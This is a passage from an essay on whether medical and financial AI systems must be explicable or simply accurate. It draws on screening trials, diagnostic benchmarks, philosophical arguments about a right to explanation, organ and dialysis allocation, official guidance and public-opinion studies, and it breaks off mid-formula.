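(cancers found at screening) ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. AI support led to about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers might otherwise have been found only at a later screening, and finding those early could save lives. Others might never have caused symptoms. The researchers have not reported deaths, so the effect on survival is unknown.

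The MASAI trial is strong evidence that hospitals can benefit from an AI system without an explanation of its scores. It compared AI support with the usual practice of trained professionals in a working screening programme. But radiologists still read every scan, so the trial does not show that the system would be safe by itself. It also did not compare the system with an interpretable one, which might have brought some of the same benefit.

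In October 2026, Microsoft announced new simulation results for its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), alongside a paper in *Science*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

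*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of this test. The system or physician reads two or three sentences about a patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and releases a finding only when asked for it. If the original report does not include a test that is ordered, the gatekeeper produces a made-up result that fits the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged only eight as potentially problematic and judged that none gave away the diagnosis. Another language model grades the final answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

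This is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam because the system has to decide what to find out. MAI-DxO also produces something that looks like an explanation. One language model plays five doctors who debate what to do next, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who watches costs. A physician can read the debate, but like other written reasoning, it may leave out what determined the answer.

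No patient received treatment on the basis of these diagnoses, so the lead of 47 percentage points does not directly measure how many people would recover. In a hospital, patients may forget symptoms or get worse while waiting for a test, and a doctor may reject a correct diagnosis. The hard cases all have a diagnosis that doctors eventually found and considered worth publishing, so they cannot show how often the system would alarm people with minor complaints or send them for needless tests. Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not with the specialist teams that hospitals often assemble for such patients. The company plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare the system's assessments with those of physicians.

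Tests on records of real patients fall between simulations and trials. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) covers a study of real emergency cases in which the model worked from text alone, without the images, sounds and nonverbal cues that doctors also use. David Reich, the chief clinical officer of Mount Sinai Health System, who did not take part in the study, described such a system as "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time". He saw the open question as how to introduce it into clinical work in ways that improve care. That question cannot be settled by measuring diagnostic accuracy alone, which is why London asks for trials.

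### The limits of validation

A test result holds for the people, equipment and working practices in the test. Yoon and colleagues describe a well-known model that told huskies from wolves in photographs by detecting snow in the background, since the wolves in its pictures happened to be standing in snow. Testing it on more pictures from the same collection would only have confirmed its accuracy, but it would have missed a wolf photographed without snow. The Mount Sinai network that recognised a type of X-ray machine had a similar flaw.

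Even a system that recognises a disease equally well everywhere can do less good in a new population. Suppose that a clinic calls back every woman with a suspicious mammogram. The share of these women who have cancer is

(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of all screened women who have cancer. In the AI-supported part of MASAI, this was about 0.8%, counting cancers found at screening and interval cancers. With the trial's sensitivity and specificity, about 30% of the women called back would have cancer. In a population where cancer is half as common, the figure would be about 18%, and more than four in five of the women called back would go through further tests without having the disease.

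Rare groups are a harder problem, because overall results can hide complete failure. Suppose that a developer tests a system on 10,000 patients, 20 of whom have a rare condition. If the system is wrong about all 20, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. A separate check on those 20 would reveal a failure that bad, but it could not establish that the system was safe for them. If the true error rate in the group is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* patients is

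(1 − *e*)^*n*

A model with an error rate of about 14% still has a 5% chance of making no errors on 20 patients, so a perfect result on a group that small doesn't rule out such a rate. London's demand for more varied test data helps, but some groups will always be too small to test reliably, and developers can check only the groups they think of. A readable model gives developers another way to notice a problem, as the asthma rule did.

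Validation also misses any harm that the chosen measure does not count. If a woman is treated for a cancer that would never have troubled her, a screening study counts the detection as a success. An explanation of the AI system's score would not reveal this harm either, because the harm depends on how the tumour would have grown. Only long follow-up of large groups can show how common such harm is, and by then the developer may have replaced the software that the trial tested.

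Sometimes a test measures the wrong thing. Yoon and colleagues cite work by Ziad Obermeyer and others on an algorithm that was applied to millions of Americans each year and was biased against Black patients. Health systems used its predictions of what patients' care would cost to decide who needed extra help. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated them as less in need. A test of how well it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem. Yoon and colleagues argue that the researchers would have found the bias more easily if they could have seen how the algorithm worked. But the researchers still found it by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' health, and anyone who knew that it predicted cost instead of illness could have seen the basic error.

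## The argument that people are owed an explanation

Many philosophers think people have a claim to understand decisions that deeply affect them, even when understanding would not change the result. On this view, a bank that had shown its model to be accurate and unbiased would still owe a rejected applicant an explanation. If explanations mattered only because they help people find a system's errors, good enough testing could make them unnecessary. If the philosophers are right, beneficence and explicability can require different things, and someone has to weigh them against each other; otherwise, explanations matter only as a way of doing good.

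### Which decisions need explaining

Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that the usual demand for explicable AI has the wrong target. In his view, decisions need explaining because of the harm they can do, whoever or whatever makes them. When his daughter hits her brother, he expects a reason from her. When she suddenly starts to dance, "I don't know" is a good enough answer, and no parent would demand that children be explicable in general. Similarly, a bank should explain why it refused a loan, whether an employee or a computer made the decision. It need not explain why its software flagged a card payment as possible fraud, since the customer can confirm the payment and all that matters is how well the software performs.

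A principle that covered every use of AI would also block useful systems. Robbins gives the example of software that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator of a possible cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Robbins says it cannot cause harm, because an operator without it would have missed the same cases. He concedes in a footnote that operators might come to rely on it and miss cases they would otherwise have caught. People do over-rely on AI in experiments, so nobody can judge such a system to be low-risk from its task alone. Robbins also thinks software for checking moles needs no explanation, because a positive result leads only to a biopsy. But if the software misses a melanoma, the patient may not get a biopsy.

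Robbins's argument narrows the principle of explicability without removing it. Floridi and colleagues had themselves asked for explanations only of "socially significant decisions". For decisions that do need explaining, such as refusing a loan, he is stricter than most defenders of the principle, because he thinks opaque machine learning should not be used to make them at all.

He then adds a catch, which he compares to the one in Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*:

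1. An explanation of a loan refusal is useful only if someone can judge whether the reasons in it are acceptable.
2. To judge this, that person must already know which considerations are acceptable.
3. Anyone who knows this can write those considerations into an ordinary program.
4. Machine learning is therefore unnecessary wherever explanations would be useful.

The argument's weak point is the assumption that someone who knows which considerations are acceptable can write the program. Suppose a lender accepts ten yes-or-no facts as relevant, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment. These facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and the lender can know that each fact is relevant without knowing how likely each kind of applicant is to repay. A model can learn that from past loans, and if the model is additive, people can still read what it has learned. A loan officer can also recognise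 a bad reason, such as the applicant's race or height, without a complete list of good ones.

The catch does show that explanations have to be judged against some standard. If a diagnostic system weighed a patient's exact eye colour, a doctor could not tell whether that was a mistake or a discovery. Robbins would have researchers test whether eye colour is linked to the disease and, if it is, add the link to a conventional program. He regards this as a gain in knowledge, which is a good reason to want explanations but does not make them a moral requirement.

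### Whether explicability is a fifth principle

Other critics accept that explanations matter morally but deny that they need a principle of their own. In 2021, Frank Ursin and two colleagues at Ulm University examined seven policy papers on AI by associations of radiologists and radiographers. All seven raised the opacity of AI systems, but none used a framework with five principles. Ursin and colleagues found that the four older principles already covered the reasons the associations gave. Preventing errors falls under beneficence and non-maleficence, giving patients enough information to consent falls under autonomy, and letting them challenge a refusal of care falls under justice. They also warned that each added principle dilutes the others and makes conflicts harder to follow.

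João Cortese and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022 from the meaning of the word "principle". They take a moral principle to be a general norm about final ends, which are things worth pursuing for their own sake. People always want explainability for the sake of something else, such as safety or consent, so Cortese and colleagues call it an epistemic requirement, meaning something people must know to satisfy the real principles.

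Jonathan Adams defended the fifth principle against both groups in 2023, arguing that they expect too much of a principle. Beauchamp and Childress placed their four principles at a middle level, between abstract moral theories and practical rules, so that people with different theories could agree on them. A principle at that level can support the others. Adams points to the mutuality principle, which Joseph DeMarco proposed in 2005 for cases where the four principles conflict. It requires people to look for a course of action that serves all of the values before they sacrifice any. This principle is about the other four and does not follow from them. Adams thinks explicability works similarly, because it lets doctors tell whether an AI system satisfies the other principles and whom to hold responsible if it does not.

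Adams adds that, under every plausible moral theory, it is reckless to use a tool one knows one cannot understand. London would reject this, since he thinks good test results can make such a tool safe to use. But Adams shows that explicability can be a principle even if it serves other ends.

Whether explicability counts as a separate principle matters less to its conflict with beneficence than it might seem. Adams accepts that explicability is subordinate to the other four principles, so his defence of it does not show that it has value apart from them. Ursin and colleagues deny that it is a separate principle, but they derive part of it from autonomy and justice, either of which can conflict with beneficence. A hospital that proved its opaque system saved more lives might still be failing to respect its patients or treat them fairly, depending on what autonomy and justice require.

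Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, treats explicability as a prima facie duty, which holds unless there is a good reason to override it. Higher diagnostic accuracy can be such a reason, as can the need to act quickly in an emergency. This fits how doctors use the older principles, but defenders of explicability still have to say what the duty is based on.

### Explanations as a means of acting for oneself

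The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh offered one of the fullest answers in 2022. She bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to pursue her own interests within institutions that have power over her. In outline, her argument has four premises:

1. People have a strong interest in being able to act on their own behalf in institutions that they cannot easily avoid.
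2. To do so, they need to know what rules the institution follows, what justifies those rules and how the institution applied them to their case.
3. Opaque decisions deprive them of this knowledge.
4. Institutions can provide it at a tolerable cost.

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because of a small unpaid bill, and tells her why. If the bill belongs to another person with the same name, she can have the record corrected. If it is hers, she can pay it and apply again, or argue that such a small bill should not count. The bank's decisions may be correct on average, and even correct in her case, but without the explanation she would not know to do any of these things.

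Some of the explanation's value lies in its results, since she may get the mortgage next year. But a test of the bank's accuracy would not measure that benefit, and she brings it about herself. The premise about lost accuracy is also easier to accept for credit files, where an interpretable model is often almost as accurate, than for brain scans.

A serious difficulty is that the explanations on offer may not support the actions they invite. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe this problem in LIME, a post hoc method that fits a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour around a single case. The bank can then tell an applicant how much more income he would have needed. But a straight line can follow a curve closely only near one point. Suppose that the black box scores applicants by

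score = 1 − 12 ÷ (income in thousands)

and approves those who score at least 0.8. Someone who earns 30,000 scores 0.6. At that point on the curve, each extra thousand adds about 0.013, so the straight line suggests that he needs another 15,000. If he comes back earning 45,000, his score is only 0.73 and the bank refuses him again. He actually needs 60,000.

The bank could avoid this mistake by running altered applications through the black box until it approved one. The applicant would then have a reliable target, although nobody would understand the model any better. This suggests that self-advocacy often requires facts about what would change a decision, which an institution can provide even for an opaque system. Vredenburgh's argument requires more, because the applicant could not tell from his own target whether other people face the same one, or argue that the rule behind it is unjust.

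Robbins raises a different objection, that the people affected could not use the explanation. A loan applicant who learns that his debts were too high for his income cannot tell whether the bank's limit is sensible. In Robbins's view, the purpose of an explanation is to give a person meaningful control over the decision, so the bank's staff should receive it. Cheon replies that control is only one purpose, because people affected by a decision also need grounds for trust. Trust is more than expecting a system to work, since an institution can betray those who trust it, while a machine that fails only disappoints those who rely on it. To deserve trust, the institution has to be competent and responsive to the interests of those who depend on it.

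Cheon's reply is persuasive about whom explanations are for, since an applicant who cannot judge a debt ratio can take the explanation to an adviser, but less so about what explanations must contain. Cheon accepts that people can justifiably trust a pill that has passed proper tests even if no one knows how it works, but argues that decisions about people are different because people also expect them to be fair.

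### Refusing someone a scarce treatment

Most low- and middle-income countries cannot afford dialysis for all patients whose kidneys have failed. Doctors in Cape Town had found that South Africa's national guidelines led to biased choices about which of these patients to treat. Moosa, Maree and colleagues (2016) describe in *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness* how they rewrote the guidelines with the people concerned. They used a framework by Norman Daniels and James Sabin, under which a fair process must be open, publish its reasons and give people a way to have decisions revised. The case did not involve AI, but it shows what patients may expect from a process that can deny them life-saving treatment.

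The argument from procedural fairness applies the same standard to AI:

1. Everyone who needs a scarce treatment has a claim to it, and some of them will have to go without.
2. A refusal is fair to them only if it rests on relevant reasons that they or someone acting for them can check and challenge.
3. Nobody can state or check the reasons behind a black-box model's ranking.
4. A hospital that follows such a ranking therefore treats the people it refuses unfairly, even if the ranking saves more lives.

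This is why Babic and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, preferred an interpretable model for allocating dialysis even at some cost in accuracy. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, make a similar case about liver transplants. For two decades, most countries have given priority to patients at the greatest risk of dying soon, usually measured by a score called MELD. In its original form, it is approximately

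3.8 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.6 × ln(creatinine) + 6.4

The three measurements come from blood tests and reflect how well the liver clears waste, how slowly the blood clots and how well the kidneys work. A patient with the test results can redo the sum and see, for instance, that each doubling of bilirubin adds about 2.6 points.

MELD does not take the donated organ into account, so a liver that could have lasted for decades may go to someone who will soon die of other causes. A British system uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient to predict who would benefit most. Its formula is harder to follow than MELD's, but people can still see how much weight each fact has. Neural networks can match livers to patients more accurately, but people cannot see how they weigh each fact. Even if the developers leave out a patient's ethnicity, occupation and address, a combination of medical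 facts may act as a proxy for them. Rueda and colleagues worry that such proxies could determine who gets a liver without anyone knowing.

The strongest objection is that more people could die under the more transparent method. Suppose that 300 patients need dialysis and a hospital has 100 places. If it allocates them with a black-box model, 85 of the patients it treats are alive two years later, compared with 82 if it uses a published points score. The three additional people who die had as strong a claim as anyone else, and their families may not think that a clearer procedure makes up for the loss.

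A defender could reply that the loss looks different to patients who don't yet know how either method would rank them. If everyone without dialysis dies, the points score lowers each patient's chance of surviving two years from about 28% to 27%. A patient might reasonably accept this in return for a process that is open to challenge. But most members of the English citizens' juries chose the more accurate system for matching kidneys, so many people might refuse the exchange. Rueda and colleagues acknowledge such findings but add that a vote cannot settle an ethical question.

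Lotteries raise another problem for the argument. If the hospital drew names from a hat, it could give losing patients no reason except chance, yet many people would consider the draw fair. A fair process therefore does not always require a reason for each result. But everyone in a lottery knows that their race, income and connections made no difference, while patients ranked by a black box cannot be sure of this. They may most need assurance that nothing irrelevant counted against them. Tests can provide some assurance, but they are less reliable when other facts about patients serve as proxies for race.

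Transparency is not enough for fairness either. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, open formula for allocating organs that weighs all the right factors but also lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Understanding this formula would make patients trust it less. Heinrichs argues that Daniels and Sabin's account of fair procedure needs amending in light of research on algorithmic fairness. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* mentions one result of that research, that a prediction tool generally cannot be fair to two groups in every sense at once if the outcome it predicts is more common in one of them.

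Suppose that 50 of 100 patients in group A would do well on dialysis, but only 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, a tool selects 80% of the patients who would do well, and 80% of those it selects do well. It then selects 50 people from group A, 10 of whom would not do well, and 20 from group B, 4 of whom would not. Among the patients who would not do well, 20% in group A get a place but only 5% in group B. Making these two rates equal would make at least one of the other two rates differ between the groups. Even if the formula were published, the hospital would still have to choose which equality to give up and defend that choice.

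Rueda and colleagues accept opaque models in some cases. If three livers are available for three suitable patients, the hospital can match them using the most accurate model, even an opaque one, because every patient gets a liver. Explanation matters more when some patients will go without. They also distinguish a prediction from the decision it informs. Even when doctors cannot explain a survival estimate, the hospital can explain why it uses the estimate and how it weighs it against other factors.

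### The doctor who can explain

In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) bases the demand for explanation on what doctors owe their patients. The American Medical Association's code of ethics requires care to be effective and to respect the patient's dignity and autonomy. Chan argues that such care requires a doctor who can explain the diagnosis and the recommended treatment. A doctor who only passes on the output of a black box cannot do this, so Chan concludes that doctors should not ordinarily rely on one, although he allows exceptions.

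He gives several reasons why good care requires explanation. Patients may refuse to believe bad news, and an explanation can help those who doubt it because they lack information. Patients are more likely to keep taking a drug with unpleasant side effects if they know why they need it, and he cites evidence that they follow treatment better when doctors answer all their questions. Patients also need reasons to choose between treatments. A system might rank options by how long patients live, while a patient might care more about avoiding pain or staying mentally alert.

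Some of these reasons concern beneficence. Whether patients accept a diagnosis and keep taking their drugs affects how many recover, and a trial could measure whether a more accurate but unexplained system does better overall. The rest of Chan's argument is about respect and does not depend on whether patients recover. He thinks a patient who asks why she received a diagnosis deserves an informative answer, which helps her understand what is happening to her and treats her as a partner in her care.

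But patients also have a claim to the right diagnosis. Chan himself cites estimates that 5% of American adults who seek outpatient care each year experience a diagnostic error, and that such errors contribute to about 10% of patient deaths. If a doctor clearly explains a wrong diagnosis, the patient gains only a false sense of understanding and may choose a treatment she would not have wanted. Respect for her choices can therefore also favour the more accurate system.

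London's comparison with lithium also challenges Chan, because doctors prescribe the drug without knowing how it works and few people think this disrespects patients. But Chan's argument concerns explanations of medical decisions, and a doctor can explain why she prescribes lithium without knowing its mechanism. She can tell a patient which symptoms point to bipolar disorder, what trials have found, what the side effects are and why another drug would suit him less well. If a black box recommends lithium, she may be unable to say why it recommended the drug for this patient.

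The distinction between a drug's mechanism and the reasons for prescribing it answers the simplest version of London's comparison. It is less effective when the doctor can find good reasons for the recommendation after seeing it, because she can then explain the treatment to the patient as she would have without the system. The hard case is a recommendation that she cannot support independently, though tests have shown it to be better than her own judgment. She could still truthfully say that the system is right more often than she is for patients like this one. That is a reason, and some patients would want to act on it, but they still would not know what about their own condition calls for the treatment.

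### Disputes over stopping treatment

Openness also matters when doctors want to stop treatment that is keeping a patient alive. They may call the treatment futile because it is very unlikely to work, or because the patient's quality of life would be too poor even if it did. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that doctors sometimes call treatment futile when the main reason is its cost. Families who suspect this need to know the real reason, since each reason would call for a different reply. They could seek a second medical opinion on a survival estimate, or use what they know of the patient to question a judgment about quality of life. If the reason is cost, they could ask how the hospital treats other patients.

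A black-box model hides only part of the reasoning behind a decision to stop treatment. It may estimate that a patient has a 2% chance of leaving hospital alive without showing how it reached that figure. It cannot determine whether 2% is too low to justify continuing treatment, so doctors would still have to give their reasons for the threshold. The hospital can also fully disclose whether it is stopping treatment because of the odds, the expected quality of life or the cost.

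The estimate may be misleading in a way that ordinary testing would not reveal. Suppose that a model predicts death for 100 patients, 10 of whom would survive with further treatment. If doctors stop treating all 100, they all die, and every prediction matches the recorded outcome. A doctor could then sincerely tell the next family that the model had never been wrong. The 2026 paper suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whose treatment continued despite a prediction of a poor outcome. Families may find an honest account of where the figures came from more useful than an explanation of how the model works.

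The paper adds that relatives misjudge what a patient would want in a third to a half of cases, so a more accurate estimate could help families choose in line with the patient's values. But a model may also add a third opinion to a dispute that already has two sides, and the family cannot ask it what would change the estimate. Families in these disputes need, among other things, to be able to question the reasons, even if the treatment ends in the same way.

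### Whether a justification is enough

Some philosophers deny that these concerns add up to a general right to explanation. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that most versions of such a right are either superfluous or impossible to satisfy. If a rejected applicant wants the bank to correct a false record, a right to see and correct the record may be all that she needs. If she wants a complete account of how a deep learning model reached its answer, nobody may be able to give it. Their dilemma is weaker against a demand for an interpretable model, because lenders can often provide one. (What the law actually grants is a separate matter.)

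Babic and colleagues think people should ask for a justification instead. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An explanation should reveal what led to a decision, and they argue that post hoc methods fail to do this for black-box models. A justification shows that the decision was a good one. They compare this with an American appeal court, which examines whether a trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons, without trying to discover what went on in the judge's mind. For an organ allocation system, they would ask whether there is an acceptable ethical case for how it distributes benefits and harms. If there is, and the system is reliable, they think people can trust it without understanding it.

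The way medicine already treats its tools supports their view. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, sets out arguments for and against requiring explanations. One argument against is that justice in healthcare has always required good reasons and a chance to challenge decisions, but never full transparency about how medical tools work. Patients have traditionally had a right to know which technology their doctors use and what its risks and benefits are, but not exactly how it works.

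A decision with a good justification can still have a bad motive. Robbins imagines an algorithm that labels a man dangerous because of his race, when he happens to be dangerous. There may be excellent reasons for the label, but the algorithm did not use them, and it will wrongly label other men of the same race. Courts also take some account of motives, since an appeal court can overturn a decision if the judge had a personal stake in the case. Examining the whole pattern of decisions, as Babic and colleagues propose, would expose many such faults, but it is less useful to a person who wants to know whether something irrelevant affected their own case.

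A hospital or bank could give that person part of an answer without explaining its model. It could show which facts would have changed the result, report how often the model is wrong about similar people, say why it uses the model, and let someone with authority reconsider the case. This would satisfy much of what Vredenburgh, Rueda and Chan ask for, but it would not tell a patient why a black box ranked her below someone else for the last dialysis place, and the claim to an explanation is hardest to dismiss in cases like hers.

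## How to weigh the two principles in a particular case

A patient who is denied the last dialysis place has a claim to know why, and the other patients have a claim to the method that saves the most lives. Neither claim always takes priority, because explicability and beneficence each hold only until a weightier consideration opposes them. Weighing them means judging which has the stronger reasons in a particular case, and being ready to judge similar cases the same way. Much of the work is establishing the facts before comparing values.

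### Specification and balancing

*The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) points out that even Beauchamp and Childress, who named the four principles of medical ethics, regard principles as guidelines that cannot settle a case on their own. They offer two tools for getting from a principle to a decision.

Specification means narrowing a principle by stating who must do what, for whom and in which circumstances. "AI systems should be explicable" gives a hospital little guidance. A specified version might be: "A hospital that uses an AI system to refuse someone a scarce treatment must tell that person which facts counted against them." This rule still lets the hospital use an opaque system that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, so it removes part of the conflict without any weighing. Each narrowing needs its own justification, because a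 vendor could otherwise specify the duty to explain so that it never covers the vendor's own product.

Balancing is for the conflicts that remain. Critics have long complained that it amounts to intuition, and Beauchamp and Childress answer with conditions that a decision-maker must meet before letting one principle override another:

1. There are better reasons for acting on the overriding principle than on the one it infringes.
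2. The aim that justifies the infringement has a realistic chance of success.
3. No morally preferable alternative is available.
4. The infringement is the smallest that will achieve the aim.
5. The decision-maker has reduced its bad effects as far as possible.
6. The decision-maker has treated everyone affected impartially.

Suppose a hospital wants to use an opaque stroke system because it is accurate. The hospital would need evidence that the system will be as accurate for its own patients, and would have to look for an interpretable model that performs as well. It should also disclose what it can about the system, give doctors a way to catch errors, and compare error rates between groups of patients. Only the first condition is purely a matter of weighing the two principles, and evidence can settle much of the rest.

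The conditions also apply to someone who gives up accuracy for explanation. A regulator who keeps the more accurate system out of hospitals infringes beneficence, and has to show that the explanations patients or doctors gain are likely to achieve something. This is hard to show for heat maps, because experiments have found little sign that they help doctors catch a system's mistakes.

### Which conflicts are real

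In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues object that this hides a conflict with beneficence. Some algorithms diagnose illnesses more accurately than doctors but cannot meet the committee's standard, and everyone who uses them might agree that the benefit outweighs the lack of a full explanation. Whittlestone and colleagues think lists of principles risk postponing the debate about such cases while appearing to have settled it.

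They propose that the field instead study tensions, which are conflicts where it appears necessary to give up one value to get another. Sometimes more of one value really does mean less of the other. But many tensions in AI are contingent, arising from the current state of technology or from how society is organised, and better methods or more resources could remove them.

Examples from credit and medicine show that some conflicts between the two principles are easier to remove than others. If an additive model predicts loan defaults as accurately as a black box, the lender faces no conflict. When a manufacturer keeps a medical monitor's algorithm secret, the conflict depends on a contract. In March 2019, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, held discussions with industry. According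 to the ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019), some senior executives and data officers thought that organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse for not explaining their systems, when the real obstacles were money and staff. The conflict is harder to remove when AI reads brain scans, because nobody yet knows how to make an accurate image model as easy to follow as a scorecard.

A contingent conflict still requires a choice today. If a hospital sees 500 suspected strokes a year and the opaque system is right ten percentage points more often than the explainable one, each year spent waiting for a better explainable system means 50 more wrong diagnoses. But adopting the opaque system may also remove the pressure to develop anything better. Whittlestone and colleagues describe this as a tension between short-term and long-term interests. They suggest accepting trade-offs that are relatively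 unproblematic while funding research that might make them unnecessary. They also warn against leaving the choice to a cost-benefit calculation, because there are often value judgements hidden in its numbers.

### What official bodies advise

The European Commission's expert group gave the firmest instructions in its 2019 ethics guidelines. Developers and users of an AI system should identify the values at stake, acknowledge any conflict openly and assess each possible trade-off by the risk it poses to ethical principles and fundamental rights. They should document their reasons, answer for the choice and keep reviewing it. If they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, they should not go ahead with the system in that form. A system that would be unacceptable for ranking patients might still be acceptable for giving their doctors a second opinion. In 2020 the group published a checklist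 for putting the guidelines into practice.

In the UK, Binns and Gallo, who worked on AI policy at the ICO, wrote in 2019 that the right balance depends on the sector, the social context and the impact on the people concerned. They thought organisations often did not have to choose between explainability and accuracy, though with deep learning they might. The ICO and the Turing Institute issued full guidance on explaining AI decisions in 2020. In van der Veer and colleagues' summary, organisations should be transparent and accountable, consider their context and reflect on the system's impact. The ICO put this guidance under review after Parliament changed data protection law in 2025.

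In its 2021 guidance on AI for health, the World Health Organization makes explainability one of six principles. It calls for systems to be as explainable as possible, in terms that suit the audience, but recognises that full explainability may reduce accuracy. In 2024 it added guidance on large models that handle text, images and other data. Neither document specifies how much accuracy a hospital may give up for explainability, or the reverse.

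PANELFIT's *Opting for the technical solution*, from an EU-funded project on research ethics and data protection, is more specific. If an interpretable and an opaque algorithm do the job equally well, developers should choose the interpretable one. If not, accuracy may matter more in healthcare, explainability is much more important in policing, and the two have similar value in recruitment. The first rule is sound, but whole sectors are too coarse a guide. Diagnosing a stroke and rationing dialysis both belong to healthcare, and the case for an explanation is far stronger in the second. (What the law requires, as opposed to what these bodies advise, is a separate matter.)

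### Factors that should move the balance

The easiest thing to establish is whether a transparent alternative exists. This requires building a good interpretable model for the same task and testing it on the same cases as the opaque system, because a weak model would not show whether a good one could match that system. If the two are equally accurate, the principles need no further weighing.

If the transparent model is still less accurate, the next step is to consider how large the gap is and how certain. The size can be measured as the number of extra errors the transparent model makes per thousand decisions. People must still judge whether transparency is worth those errors, and the figure is only as reliable as the test behind it. A gap found on one hospital's old records deserves less weight than one found in a trial, where researchers can also see whether patients did better.

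The risk of serious harm can be a reason to favor either explicability or accuracy. The EU group wrote that the need for explicability depends partly on how severe the consequences of a wrong output would be. Many people conclude instead that accuracy should come first when lives are at stake. If an explanation would help someone notice a wrong output in time, greater harm is a reason to require one. Otherwise, it is a reason to prefer the system that makes fewer errors.

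Whether a decision can be reversed also has a mixed effect on how much an explanation matters. A rejected loan applicant can use an explanation to correct a record and apply again, but less is at stake because the refusal need not be final. In an emergency, there is no time to use an explanation. Explanations matter most when a decision is irreversible but not urgent, such as withdrawing life support, because the family has time to question the reasons beforehand and cannot correct a mistake afterward. The ICO's report lists urgency among its seven factors, along with whether the person can change the facts that counted against them.

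People who can refuse an opaque system without losing much can decide for themselves whether its accuracy is worth the lack of an explanation. A patient who can ask a doctor to read the same scan has that choice. Someone who needs a licence from the only authority that issues it does not, so they have a stronger claim to know the reasons for a decision and to challenge them.

Two more of the ICO's factors, the scope for bias and whether the data come from a scientific or a social process, concern how far anyone can trust the measured accuracy. Unlike a blood test, a manager's rating reflects the manager as well as the employee, so a model can score highly by reproducing the manager's prejudices.

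Two people can use these factors to find where they disagree, even though the factors do not add up to a score. Often the disagreement will be about a fact, such as whether doctors would catch more errors with an explanation.

### What the public and professionals prefer

The English citizens' juries are still unusual because they put the choice directly to people who had spent days learning about it. Jurors chose among three systems that were right 75%, 85% and 95% of the time. The table shows how many of the 36 jurors chose each system, and how many thought it very or fairly important for the individual to receive an explanation.

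| Scenario | 75%, full explanation | 85%, partial explanation | 95%, no explanation | Explanation important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Job recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Reoffending | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

According to HeRC, a health data research centre, one juror reasoned that an explanation was not essential in a matter of life or death. Jurors also thought patients could do little with an explanation, because the medical facts behind the decision could not be changed. In recruitment and criminal justice, they wanted explanations so that people could challenge a decision, improve their chances next time or see that there was no bias. No juror wanted explanations in every context, and only one wanted AI decisions explained where humans would not normally explain theirs.

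The jurors chose between systems whose accuracy differed by ten or twenty percentage points. On tabular data, the measured gap between a black box and a good additive model is usually a few points at most. A juror who gave up an explanation of a stroke diagnosis to avoid 100 errors per thousand patients might not do so to avoid 20. The ICO acknowledges that the design may have overemphasised the accuracy of some systems, and that jurors heard little about the systems' robustness.

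Nussberger and colleagues found that the public wants both accuracy and explainability when they don't have to choose. People rated explainability well above "moderately important" at every level of accuracy described to them, from 60% to 90%. Their ratings were about the same whether the AI made the decision or only advised a person. When people had to choose, high stakes moved them further towards accuracy, but in the largest study, with 1,344 Americans, the effect was tiny (0.06 standard deviations). A random person who read about high stakes would lean further towards accuracy than a random person who read about low stakes only about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

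The question may also have favoured accuracy. People moved a slider between a system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite qualities, and few would want a system that is not at all accurate. The researchers add that defining accuracy in terms of mistakes may have made it sound more valuable.

How people rank the principles depends on the question they are asked. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to make 11 choices between pairs of AI systems for medicine, lending or education. Each system came with four ethical principles from a list of 11. The researchers used the choices to estimate a weight for each principle. Privacy ranked first at 0.226, transparency third at 0.155 and beneficence eighth at 0.076. Transparency weighed about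 twice as much as beneficence, which seems to contradict the juries.

The statistical model shows how little this means for a single choice. If *V* is the sum of the weights of a system's principles, the chance that someone prefers system A to system B is

*P*(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*V*(B) − *V*(A)))

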